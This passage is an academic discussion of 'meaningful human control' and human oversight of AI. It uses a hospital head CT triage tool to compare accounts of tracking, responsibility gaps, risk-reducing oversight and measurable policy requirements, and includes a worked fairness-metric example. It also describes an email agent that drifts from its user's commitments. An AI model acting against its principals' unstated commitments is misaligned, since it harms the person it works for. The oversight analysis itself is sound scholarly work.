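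How much they must understand is less clear. They might only need to know how the tool usually behaves, or they might need expert knowledge of its inner logic. Kozlovski thinks the framework is deliberately vague about this so that people can adapt it to different settings.

The hardest objection is that tracking depends on "relevant" reasons, which the theory doesn't identify. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) concede this in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, where they describe the choice of agents and reasons as mostly a matter for society, which nobody should standardise once and for all. That may be right, but then a hospital can't check whether its tool satisfies the condition until it has decided whose reasons count and which ones, and it hoped the condition would provide much of that guidance.

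Kozlovski adds that even if everyone agreed on the reasons, those reasons might not favour one option over the others. Suppose one patient has a probable bleed and another may have a clot, and the best doctors, knowing all the facts, find that neither clearly deserves to go first. Whichever scan the tool puts at the top, the reasons don't determine that choice. If the other patient's family later asks about it, the person responsible can explain why both cases were urgent, but not why the tool put one ahead of the other.

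### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could use. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists and designers, brainstormed possible solutions, sorted them by theme and reduced them to four properties. Each is described below with an example from the hospital.

1. *The system has an explicit moral operating domain, and the AI stays inside it.* Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving works. The group wants designers to add where a system ought to operate, not just where it can. A hammer can injure somebody, but that doesn't make it an acceptable use. The head CT tool may be able to reorder any list, but perhaps it shouldn't do so while a possible clot is waiting.
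2. *People and AI have appropriate and compatible representations* of the situation and of each other. This fails if the radiologist takes an unflagged scan to mean "no bleed", when it means only that the tool's score fell below a threshold.
3. *People's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.* A radiologist who must answer for long waits but can't change the order of the list has too much responsibility for their power.
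4. *There are explicit links between what the AI does and what people aware of their moral responsibility do.* If the tool starts flagging fewer scans, the hospital should be able to find the person who approved the new threshold, and that person should have known what they were approving.

The third property is probably the most useful, because it helps readers identify a common arrangement in which a company blames someone it hasn't given enough power. The group's example is a car that can usually complete a trip by itself, as its maker advertises. The driver must still supervise it constantly, but the car doesn't check whether they are paying attention.

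The list's weakness is that it came from a brainstorm, which can produce good ideas but can't show that a system with all four properties is under control, or that a system without one of them isn't. The first property also raises the question of whose reasons count again, since somebody has to decide which values limit the operating domain.

### Scoring a car for tracing

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues went further and put numbers on tracing. Their method scores each person involved with a vehicle, out of 5, on four aspects: exercising operational control, being involved, understanding the system and being able to use it, and understanding their own moral responsibility. For each aspect, an assessor takes the highest score that anyone achieves. The running score can then stay level or fall, but never rise:

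running score = the lower of (previous running score, best score on this aspect)

In a trial on a car that can drive itself or let a human drive, the best scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2. The running score therefore fell from 5 to 4 to a final 2 out of 5. Somebody was in control of the car for most purposes, but nobody understood the car or their responsibility for it very well.

The scores record an assessor's impressions, so they are less objective than they look. Taking the best score on each aspect separately can also mislead. Suppose the engineer behind the head CT tool gets 5 for understanding it and 1 for appreciating moral responsibility, while the radiologist gets 1 and 5. The method, as the paper describes it, records 5 on both aspects. But tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, and here nobody does. A hospital that borrows the method should score each person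 across the last two aspects before comparing people.

### Accounts that start from risk

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by contrast, Sarah Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose four conditions that must be met for a person to do this reliably.

- *Causal power.* The person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work, or a report that everyone ignores, is only a "pseudo-option".
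- *Epistemic access.* They know enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- *Self-control.* They can decide on an action and carry it out. Overseeing a fleet of vehicles might be so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions.* They want to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Their account looks close to tracing, but differs from it because a person can be fully responsible and still oversee badly. A radiologist who understands the tool and has time to correct it, but doesn't care, would be a suitable person to blame for a missed bleed but not an effective overseer.

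They accept that other conceptions of effectiveness are viable, and that someone who put accuracy or liability first might define it differently. The more serious objection is that people may be unable to meet the conditions. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy whose criticism they discuss, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to. Developers often build AI to outperform the human experts who then have to catch its mistakes.

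*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the March 2026 framework by Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer, Tim Miller and others from the Dagstuhl seminar, shifts attention from the person overseeing the system to the result of the oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to "sufficiently" reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People must monitor the system and intervene when their judgement, predefined criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

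The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight can stop or change a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many outputs together, for instance to see whether the tool is getting worse, and changing the system accordingly. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. The overseers need not be the same people for each layer. The framework also includes a template for documenting these arrangements.

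One of the framework's examples is a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. In that example, the radiologist who reviews the tool's flags is a user, while the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who watch for a decline in performance. But elsewhere the framework describes a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient as a real-time overseer. The boundary between using a tool and overseeing it is therefore less sharp than the diagram of layers suggests, and a hospital could classify the same person as a user or an overseer.

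Measuring oversight by harm keeps attention on patients, but the hospital can't observe how many people would have been harmed without the oversight, so it needs a comparison to tell whether its arrangement works. Total harm can also fall while the same group keeps bearing the risk. If the tool saves several patients with obvious bleeds but regularly delays those with possible clots, the framework's definition of effectiveness doesn't by itself show what is wrong with that.

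### Necessary people and people who can correct

Baum and Laux begin by describing only what causes what, setting aside responsibility and results. They distinguish between a gate and a switch, a difference that older scales of automation overlook. At one level of a well-known scale, the computer acts only if a human approves. At the next level, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Although these levels are adjacent on the scale, if the person falls asleep, the computer does nothing at the first and goes ahead at the second.

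They also group the people who can correct a system by when those people act. A person watching live may be able to change the current decision. Someone who reviews last week's logs can change only future decisions, and someone who sets limits beforehand shapes what the system may decide at all. To count as an overseer, a person must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who watches carefully and never needs to intervene can qualify, but someone who approves every output without thinking does not.

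The same person may be both necessary and corrective, like a radiologist who signs reports and also watches for faults in the tool. Baum and Laux see a conflict here, because a person who helps to run a process may find it hard to judge it from a distance. Long use of a system can also change how its users think. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come from an early-warning system. That clinician's decision to overrule the system is no longer fully independent of it.

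This account is the clearest about structure, but its conclusion depends on which process is described. A vendor can pick the one that makes the human role look strongest, such as the signed report instead of the order of the list. Baum and Laux also admit that "substantially" has no agreed threshold, so a hospital using their definition of an overseer must still decide how much safety is enough.

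### What the critics doubt

Some critics question whether human control is the right goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three common objections to autonomous weapons: machines can't make the distinctions that the law of war requires, it is wrong in principle to let a machine control life and death, and nobody may be responsible when something goes wrong. Supporters of meaningful human control hope it will answer all three. The philosopher Linda Eggert has challenged that hope on each point: compliance with the law, dignity and responsibility.

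People break the law of war too, so if machines ever complied better than soldiers, a concern for compliance would count against human control. A victim of a careless commander isn't obviously treated with more dignity than a victim of a machine. There may also be ways to assign responsibility without human control. The same questions apply in hospitals. If the head CT tool missed fewer bleeds when radiologists could not overrule it, patient safety would be a poor argument for letting them overrule it. Anyone who still wanted radiologists to have that power would need a different argument, and there might be one.

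Scott Robbins objects that the term "meaningful human control" has many meanings. *Human-controllable AI* reports that he takes "meaningful" to refer to what people need in order to regulate a machine and accept moral accountability for it. The chapter isn't very reliable, since it credits the term to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in one place and to Article 36 in another. But the accounts above support Robbins's general point. Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use "meaningful" mainly for control that secures responsibility. If people use one term for solutions to different problems, it is a mistake to ask which of them has found its true meaning.

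### Are there responsibility gaps?

A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done through an automated system and no human can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument for such gaps in 2004. People can be responsible for what a machine does only if they can control and predict it well enough. Machines that learn may be too hard to control and predict, so there may be nobody to hold responsible when one of them does harm.

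Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, give a medical example. A radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI tool, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has perhaps disagreed with the tool before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

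People who deny that such cases leave a gap usually argue in one of two ways. Some appeal to accepted standards, arguing that if the tool has passed its tests and doctors widely accept it, deferring to it was not wrong, even though the patient died. They also point out that doctors' own judgement is often hard to explain. Others hold the person who chose to use the tool responsible, since people normally remain responsible for what they delegate.

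Lang and colleagues answer that the appeal to standards assumes, rather than proves, that good clinical practice is enough to make the decision morally acceptable. They also argue against passing responsibility back to the radiologist, because he used the tool to decide what to believe and didn't simply hand over a task. He may deserve some of the blame, but it seems strange for him to bear all of it just because the tool can't bear any.

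Their solution is for clinicians, hospitals, programmers and companies to each voluntarily accept some responsibility for harm that is not, strictly speaking, their fault. This would deal with the responsibility gap without giving anyone more control over the tool. If it works, the claim that we need human control to avoid responsibility gaps is too strong. It may not work if companies accept responsibility in their marketing but deny it in court.

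Part of the dispute comes from how responsibility gaps are defined. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes them as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues also include cases in which it is unclear who is responsible. In 2025 Veluwenkamp proposed replacing the single concept with two narrower ones, epistemic and normative gaps. Roughly, an epistemic gap is a difficulty in finding out who is responsible, while a normative gap arises when nobody is responsible but somebody should be. The hospital can reduce epistemic gaps with better records, but if nobody had the knowledge and power to prevent the harm, even perfect records would only show that nobody was responsible.

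The driving paper instead divides responsibility by type. There can be a gap in blame, in people's ability to explain a system's behaviour to others, in public officials' ability to account for that behaviour, and in people's capacity to meet their duties before something goes wrong. A named radiologist who can explain every report might close the gap in explanation but not the others. If a vendor claims in a contract that there is "no responsibility gap", the hospital should ask which kind of responsibility the vendor means and who has accepted it.

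### Whose reasons should the system track?

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues offer an answer to the main objection to tracking. They discuss AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, and give the example of one that manages the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, so if she approved each one, she might as well do the work herself. Each time the agent declines a meeting, its decision seems reasonable. Over a week, however, the decisions form a pattern she would never have chosen, in which refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision because their requests tend to arrive at short notice.

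The agent followed reasons close to each action, such as a full calendar, but missed a more distant one, her commitment to teaching. Baum and colleagues want her to write down such commitments before the agent starts, along with the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then check what it did and revise the instructions.

Veluwenkamp had argued that a system should respond to good reasons, not merely to whatever moves its user. But he also recognised that if a good reason, such as preventing suffering, is a reason for everybody, then a system that follows it isn't following anybody in particular, and tracking can't help to show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from roles. On their view, the agent should track the researcher's reasons because she supervises these students and so has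 a special duty to them. Even if everybody has some reason to care about education, this duty is hers, and she must answer for how the agent treats it.

The reply is persuasive for a personal assistant with one user. Baum and colleagues accept that it limits their framework to cases in which somebody occupies such a role. At the hospital, several people do, and their duties differ. The radiologist owes care to the patient on the screen, the head of department to everyone on the list, and the emergency doctor to the patient who may have a clot. Each change the tool makes to the list could look reasonable, like each declined meeting, while patients with possible clots wait longer every night. Roles help to identify who should take part in setting the tool's priorities, but somebody still has to decide between their duties when these conflict. The patients who wait have no role in setting those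 priorities, although Baum and colleagues want affected people to be able to challenge the results.

### Two versions of the head CT tool

To see how much the choice of account matters, imagine two ways of running the tool.

In the *signing version*, the tool flags scans and reorders the list as before. One tired radiologist signs every report, gives unflagged scans a few seconds each, and almost never disagrees with the tool. Nobody studies how the tool performs over time.

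In the *monitoring version*, the tool sends its results straight to the emergency doctors without anyone reviewing individual cases. A senior radiologist and a safety officer have set its priorities with the emergency department, understand its weaknesses and accept responsibility for it. They track its waiting times live, re-read a sample of scans every day, and can halt it at any moment, after which radiologists read the scans as usual. This version is a thought experiment, not a recommendation to hospitals.

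| Account | Signing version | Monitoring version | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Passes | Fails | Whether a person takes part in each decision |
| A human decision in every case | Doubtful | Fails | Whether somebody really considers this patient |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably fails | Can pass | Whether the system follows the doctors' reasons, and somebody understands it and their responsibility |
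| Four design properties | Fails | Can pass | Whether responsibility matches power, among other things |
| Four conditions for effective oversight | Fails | Passes for a decline in the tool; fails for a single missed bleed | Which risk the person is supposed to reduce |
| *Keeping an Eye on AI* | Probably fails | Depends on the results | Whether oversight reduces harm |
| Baum and Laux | The radiologist is necessary but isn't an overseer | Two overseers | Whether somebody is prepared and able to correct the system |
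| Baum and colleagues | Fails | Can pass | Whether people with the right roles set the priorities and revise them |

The signing version satisfies only the weakest account. The radiologist can refuse to sign, but lacks the time to learn when to refuse. If control requires a real human decision in every case, a few seconds is probably too little time to make one. Some of the other verdicts could change with the facts. With half as many scans and good training, the same signature might satisfy Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

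The accounts differ much more on the monitoring version. Two skilled people have real power over the tool, but they use that power mainly to protect future patients. If the tool misses a bleed at night and the scan isn't in the sample, nobody will correct the result before it reaches the emergency doctor. On Baum and Laux's account, the pair can still be overseers, because an overseer doesn't have to take part in each decision. Someone who thinks every patient is owed a human decision will consider this irrelevant.

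### Disagreements about words and about purposes

Describing each version without the words "control" and "oversight" could show what kind of disagreement this is. The vendor, Baum and Laux might all agree that in the signing version a radiologist signs every report, the signature is necessary, and nobody is watching the tool. If the vendor claims nothing more, the dispute was about words, and using separate terms for the two roles ends it.

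That doesn't work for the monitoring version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 patients a year suffer serious harm from missed bleeds under the signing version and 8 under the monitoring version. Somebody who wants oversight to reduce harm has good reason to prefer monitoring. Somebody who thinks a doctor should consider every patient can accept both numbers and still object, because no doctor looked at those 8 scans before the results went out. A third person may care most whether anyone can fairly be held accountable to the 8 families. Better definitions won't change the fact that these people want different things from oversight.

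Sterz and colleagues see no obvious conflict between reducing risk and goals such as responsibility. Often there is none, since knowledge and power help with both. But the radiologist who deferred to the tool about the tumour is a difficult case for them. If the tool was more reliable than he was, deferring probably reduced the risk to his patients overall, and it also made responsibility for this patient's death hard to assign.

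A theoretical gap appears when a policy requires "meaningful human control", everyone agrees on the facts, and serious accounts of the term still lead to opposite answers, with nothing in the policy to show which account applies. Some differences in the table are not gaps of this kind. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives no verdict on the monitoring version without data on harm, so the remedy is to collect that data. Philosophers may also go on disagreeing about control without causing the hospital any difficulty, provided that its policy makes clear which conception it uses.

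By this test, a policy containing only that phrase has a theoretical gap for the monitoring version. The gap is much smaller for the signing version, which fails nearly every account that requires more than a person's presence. The hospital can therefore reject the signing version now, without waiting for a settled definition of meaningful human control.

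## Deciding how far to define the term, and writing requirements that can be tested

The hospital has rejected the signing version but still has to write a policy for whatever it runs instead. Suppose the draft contains one sentence about control: "The head CT tool operates under meaningful human control." The policy's writers could define "meaningful human control" once for every use, work out what it requires in each setting, replace it with narrower terms, or deliberately leave it open. There are reasonable arguments for each choice.

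### One definition, or one for each setting

The best argument for a single definition is that people in different places can rely on it. Patients get the same protection in every hospital, inspectors can compare departments, and no manager can quietly weaken the duty. A fixed definition is also the fairest choice where a breach can bring criminal penalties, as in Italy.

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, cite some companies' commitments not to develop technology for autonomous weapons as an example of a specific principle. Such a commitment guides action, and outsiders can hold a company to it, but it matters in only one sector and many people reject it. A single definition of human control would have the same drawbacks. One exact enough for a radiology reading list would probably be useless for an insulin pump, and people who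 hold other conceptions of control would oppose it.

The alternative is to specify the term separately for each setting. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) uses informed consent in medicine as its model. Doctors seek consent because it protects patients' autonomy, and ethicists usually divide informed consent into three conditions. Patients must receive clear and relevant information (disclosure) in a form they can understand (comprehension), and they must decide without undue influence (voluntariness). Ethics committees, review boards and professional bodies then settle the details, such as how much a patient has to understand, or how doctors can give an opinion without pressing it on the patient. These bodies set different requirements for emergency medicine and ordinary clinics, and have been revising them for decades.

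The three conditions stay the same while the procedures vary, so people can specify a term locally without each choosing their own meaning. But the model also shows that this takes a lot of work. Medicine had committees with the expertise and time to do it, while a small clinic buying an AI tool may have only one manager with a few hours to spend on it.

### Narrower terms, or an open one

Replacing the term is often the quickest remedy. Instead of "meaningful human control", a policy could require a signature on every report, the power to override the tool and a monthly audit. Whittlestone and colleagues describe a similar argument from bioethics. Clouser and Gert complained that the principle of justice leaves readers to decide what is just. They thought such principles mask moral disagreements that people would do better to state openly.

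Narrower terms can end a dispute about words, but not one about what people want from control. The hospital could have the signature, the override and the audit, and its staff could still not know whether the three are enough. The broad term is worth keeping, perhaps in the policy's statement of purpose, so that someone keeps asking that question.

The best-known defence of leaving questions open comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In the 1990s he described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people accept a general principle but disagree about particular cases, or agree on the right result in a case for different reasons. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, proposing that people concerned about AI's near-term problems and people concerned about its long-term risks could cooperate without first resolving their disagreements.

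This is a good reason to leave the theory of human control open, but a much weaker one for leaving the requirement open. A radiologist who cares about responsibility and a safety officer who cares about harm can agree, for different reasons, that no unflagged scan should wait more than 30 minutes. That gives the night staff a rule they can act on, which an agreement only to "ensure meaningful human control" would not.

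Whittlestone and colleagues warn that high-level principles can look like the result of a serious debate when they have only postponed it. People who leave a term undefined on purpose can reduce this risk by recording that the choice was deliberate, who will define the term, and by when.

### Are undefined principles useless?

Luke Munn, a critic of AI ethics, takes a harsher view and calls AI principles "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless". Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) quote him in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, and also cite a 2018 study of software engineering students and professional developers. Participants who had read a code of ethics gave much the same survey answers as those who had not.

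Björn Lundgren defended ethical guidelines in a reply to Munn. Other researchers blame the way people use codes rather than the codes. Den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning for precision medicine* that when studies failed to show that codes worked, observers concluded that developers didn't know how to apply them. Den Braven and her colleagues think this diagnosis can mislead too, because people who respond by simplifying and reorganising the codes often treat information about a solution as the solution itself.

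The 2018 result is evidence against expecting people's judgement to change because they were given a code. It isn't evidence against a principle that an institution has turned into duties, training and checks, since reading a code involves none of these. Informed consent would also have been ineffective if doctors had only read about it. Munn's criticism is fair for a principle that nobody specifies, and many hospitals still haven't specified "meaningful human control".

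| Choice | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one definition | The same decision recurs in similar form, or a breach brings a penalty | The definition suits one setting and fails in others |
| Specify it setting by setting | People share a purpose but work in different conditions, and somebody competent can do the work | Whoever specifies the duty makes it easy for themselves |
| Replace it with narrower terms | One name covers several requirements that are clear by themselves | Nobody asks whether the parts add up to enough |
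| Leave it open on purpose | Nobody has to act on the text yet, and a named body will complete it | The postponed debate never takes place |

The choices can be combined. An international declaration might leave the term undefined, a regulator might set a few minimum duties, and a hospital might specify the rest in narrower terms.

### Exact definitions of fairness that conflict

An exact definition of human control may not end the argument about it. Fairness is a good test case because researchers have proposed dozens of competing definitions and metrics for it, as Sahlgren (2023) notes in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures*.

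*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, classes justice and fairness as essentially contested, even though it cites a survey of AI policy documents in which they varied less across countries and cultures than any other notion. For example, "fair" might mean "not arbitrary", but an arbitrary decision could be one that nobody could predict, one that ignored the rules, or one that had no rational basis. A system that fines every speeding driver equally isn't arbitrary in any of these ways, but many people would still call it unfair to somebody rushing to see a sick relative in hospital.

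Mathematical definitions avoid that kind of vagueness. In an invented example, a lender uses software to decide which loan applicants to refuse. The lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In Group A, 200 applicants would default, compared with 50 in Group B. In both groups, the software refuses 90% of the applicants who would default and 10% of those who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
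|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted | 180 of 200 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Refused, would have repaid | 80 of 800 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

This is fair under one exact definition, because good borrowers are equally likely to be refused in both groups. It is unfair under another, because a refusal is a much less reliable sign that someone would have defaulted in Group B, where two thirds of the people refused would have repaid.

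Suppose the lender improves the software for Group B so that it refuses 20 good borrowers instead of 95. Now 45 of the 65 refusals in Group B are correct, which is 69%, the same as in Group A. But the software refuses 2% of good borrowers in Group B, compared with 10% in Group A, so it now meets the second definition but no longer meets the first.

Better software wouldn't remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default (the base rate), *t* the share of defaulters the software refuses, *f* the share of good borrowers it refuses, and *c* the share of refusals that are correct. Among *N* applicants, there are *t* × *p* × *N* correct refusals and *f* × (1 − *p*) × *N* mistaken ones. The ratio of mistaken to correct refusals is also (1 − *c*) / *c*. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for *f* gives:

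*f* = *t* × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *c*) / *c*]

If *t* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* must also differ, unless the software never refuses a good borrower or never catches a defaulter. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg with two colleagues, published proofs of such conflicts in 2016 and 2017.

So exact definitions alone don't end the disagreement. Everyone can agree on the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide which definition matters more. The exactness did help, though, because people who were arguing about the word "fair" can now argue about whether to protect good borrowers from refusal equally or to make refusals equally reliable, and they can see who loses under each option.

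According to Sahlgren, a metric also needs a threshold before anyone can act on it, because otherwise the user has to judge how much unfairness is too much. Sahlgren adds that users need a rule for when several metrics conflict, and that the people applying the metrics must have the necessary skills and resources and know that the duty is theirs. These requirements apply equally to measures of human control.

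### Conflicts within human control

Whittlestone and colleagues recommend looking for tensions before writing standards. They define a tension as a conflict between important values or goals in which achieving one seems to require giving up the other. Some tensions are strict trade-offs, while others result from current technology or the way people have organised their work. A tension can also arise within a single principle, as it does for fairness.

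At the hospital, control has to protect both the patient with a flagged scan and the patient with an unflagged one. With only one radiologist on duty, time spent on one scan delays the other, so the trade-off is unavoidable that night. Over a longer period, the hospital could ease it by paying for a second radiologist on call, or by having the vendor change the tool so that an unflagged scan moves up the list as it gets older.

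Policy writers should therefore ask whether they could reduce the trade-off before they write a rule for it. If the hospital decides that a second radiologist costs too much, it should record this as a decision about how long patients may wait. Otherwise the wait will look like an unavoidable effect of the tool. Whittlestone and colleagues think that weighing costs and benefits can inform such decisions but can't settle them, because the figures often depend on unstated value judgements. They also want the people affected to have a say.

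### From a concept to a score

Political scientists have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy. In 2001, Robert Adcock and David Collier described four levels of measurement, from a broad concept to scores for particular cases. These levels fit the head CT tool well.

1. *The background concept* is everything people mean by the term. For human control, this includes responsibility, safety, dignity and the power to intervene.
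2. *The stated conception* (Adcock and Collier call it the "systematized concept") is the reading the hospital adopts. It might be: "The hospital controls the reading list if its doctors decide how long a patient may wait, and a trained person can and does change the order before anyone waits longer." This reading is about preventing harmful delays. It doesn't promise a human decision every time the tool moves a scan, and the policy should admit that.
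3. *Indicators* are things somebody can observe. One is the share of unflagged scans that a radiologist reads within 30 minutes, where "reads" means opening the scan and recording whether it shows a bleed. Another is whether the person on duty has trained on the tool. A third is whether the list returns to order of arrival when somebody switches off the reordering in a drill.
4. *Scores* are the results for a particular department and month.

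The 30-minute limit is invented, and real doctors would have to choose one from clinical evidence. They would also make a moral choice when they turned indicators into a score. Suppose that in one month the tool leaves 850 scans unflagged and radiologists read 816 of them (96%) in time, which meets a 95% target. On day shifts they read 646 of 650 in time (over 99%), but on night shifts only 170 of 200 (85%). Of the 34 patients who waited too long, 30 came at night. A single monthly figure would not show this difference, so the hospital has to decide whether night patients are owed the same standard.

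Working back up the levels also helps. If radiologists keep finding that patients were safe after 40 minutes or in danger after 15, the hospital may need a different limit, or separate limits for different symptoms.

### Does the score measure control?

A measure is valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied social scientists' checks of validity to computer systems. They describe more checks than a hospital is likely to need, but the following ones would catch the most likely mistakes.

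The hospital should begin with reliability, because a score that changes with the person calculating it can't be valid. One analyst might measure the wait from when the scan finishes, and another from when the images reach the reading list. If the transfer takes ten minutes, they will report different waits for the same patient.

Indicators have content validity if they cover the whole conception. Waiting time measures delay, but not whether the radiologist looked at the scan properly or could have moved it sooner. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists five preconditions for oversight that are useful for finding such omissions. Overseers must have access to the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be capable of acting, and an effective action must be feasible at that moment. The three example indicators give little evidence of whether a busy radiologist would notice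 that an unflagged scan had been waiting for 25 minutes. An alert on the list might help, but the hospital would have to test whether people respond to it.

Discriminant validity is the check that a measure isn't picking up something else. The override rate, the share of flags that radiologists dismiss, depends on the tool as well as the radiologists, so it doesn't measure control alone. A low rate, like the frequent agreement that concerns the ICO, proves little by itself, and a high rate may only mean that the tool raises many false alarms. Waiting time has a similar weakness, since patients also wait longer when too few radiologists are working. The log should therefore record how many later scans the tool moved ahead of each late one.

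The hospital can test predictive validity by checking whether better scores are associated with less harm. Serious harm from a delayed scan may be too rare for one department to detect a pattern, so hospitals using the same tool would have to combine their data.

Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. A radiologist under pressure to meet a 30-minute limit may record "no bleed" after a glance. Blanchard and colleagues think organisations that measure compliance only with numbers will probably get superficial compliance. The hospital can guard against this by having another radiologist re-read a sample of scans and discussing the late cases individually instead of just counting them.

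These checks can only test validity, which Adcock and Collier separated from arguments about the background concept. If someone rejects the hospital's conception because it doesn't promise every patient a human decision, more data on waiting times can't resolve that objection.

### Enabling, exercising and evaluating control

Even a valid measure doesn't specify who has to do what. To address this, Hille and colleagues proposed dividing human control in health into the strands of enabling, exercising and evaluating it. People who enable control decide its purpose and set up the conditions for it. People who exercise it act on the system or monitor it. Evaluators check whether control existed and, separately, whether it served its purpose. For example, radiologists could meet the 30-minute limit every night and still fail to prevent harm if the limit was too long.

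Hille and colleagues found that writers on health often considered only designers as enablers and only clinicians as controllers. The scheme corrects this habit, as Hille and colleagues wanted more attention to patients, relatives and institutions. They also stressed that the strands aren't stages to complete once, because evaluators' findings should change what enablers and controllers do. However, three headings aren't a specification, and a hospital could write something vague under each.

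The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* supplies more of the detail. One part covers the task, the AI system, the people using or affected by it, and their organisation. Another covers the oversight task, the technology that supports it, the overseers and their organisation. For each layer of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance), the person filling in the template then describes how people monitor the system, assess risks, decide what to do and intervene.

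The template's developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT scans. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that responsibility could get lost between two formally appointed overseers. A template should catch this kind of mistake, but a trial by its own developers can't show how well other people would use it.

Their completed example for head CT would save the hospital some work. It lists conditions in which such a tool may perform poorly, such as patient movement, changes after surgery, and scanners unlike those in its training data. In the example, radiologists may change the order in which they review cases, and senior staff look for patterns every week or month and can suspend the tool.

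But the example mentions turnaround targets without setting any, and leaves radiologists free to accept, reject or ignore the tool's output. It sets no score at which anyone must suspend the tool. This is reasonable in a general illustration, but a hospital that copied it would have a long document with the same theoretical gap as its one-sentence policy. The template also has no separate heading for who evaluates the oversight itself, so the hospital should add one.

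Combining the strands with the template gives the hospital a first draft.

| Strand | Where it belongs in the template | Draft answer for the reading list |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | AI system, oversight technology, organisation | The vendor supplies a log of every move and a way to hold a scan in place. The hospital trains radiologists and pays for a second one on call. |
| Exercising | Real-time oversight | The duty radiologist watches the waiting times, moves scans and calls for help. Emergency doctors can mark a scan as urgent. |
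| Evaluating | Systemic and compliance oversight, with an added heading for the evaluator | The patient safety office scores each month's waits, checks for harm, and reports to the radiologists, the hospital's management and the vendor. |

### Can each hospital define the duty to suit itself?

Local specification has a weakness, because the hospital that writes the standard also has to meet it. If its radiologists already read 85% of night scans in time, managers may set the standard at 85% because the hospital already meets it.

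Blanchard and colleagues found a related problem in guidance from the US Defense Innovation Unit. They object that it leaves decisions about what is ethically acceptable entirely to local researchers, developers and operators, who may lack the expertise to make them. The guidance includes questions such as whether the team has identified the relevant stakeholders, but no criteria for who counts as one, so a team that has spoken only to its own managers could answer yes.

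They think each organisation should decide how specific to make its guidance, in consultation with the people who have a stake in it. They don't conclude that one central body should write every detail. More specific guidance gives better instructions for a particular case, but general guidance is easier to apply consistently across many. So the organisation should settle the standard openly instead of leaving it to whoever is on shift.

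Keeping the vague wording wouldn't prevent the abuse either. A hospital that promises only "meaningful human control" can also interpret the phrase however it likes, and outsiders have no specific standard to hold it to. If it publishes a limit of three hours, other doctors can at least say that the limit is dangerous. But publicity may not be enough to get the limit changed, so the hospital needs further safeguards.

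- *Outside minimums.* The hospital may add to existing laws, professional standards and patients' rights, but not subtract from them. A professional body of radiologists could supply the missing limit on how long an unflagged scan may wait.
- *Limits chosen before results.* The doctors should choose the waiting limit from clinical evidence and record their reasons before they see how the department performs. Any later change should come with its own published reason.
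- *A separate evaluator.* The people who calculate the scores should not report to the department they are scoring.
- *Patients among the authors.* The Atlantic Council argues that identifying what justice requires should include the communities most affected. At the hospital, these include people whose scans the tool is likely to leave unflagged.

An experiment by den Braven and colleagues suggests another quick step. They asked 20 developers, in five groups, to plan a machine-learning tool for patients at risk of diabetes. The groups then repeated the task after being told that their imaginary employer, a health system, also provided their own medical care. Comments about social and ethical issues rose from under 10% of their notes to almost 30%. The sample was small, and every group did the changed task last, so part of the increase may have come from having already covered the technical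 questions. The study counted comments and didn't test whether anyone built a better tool. Still, the hospital's committee would need only a few minutes to discuss the limit as if one of its own members were waiting with an unflagged scan.

These safeguards work best where the institution broadly wants what the affected people want. Most hospitals want to find bleeds, but an insurer deciding which claims to refuse has a stronger interest in a weak duty. A regulator therefore has more reason to define the term itself in the insurer's case and leave less to the company.
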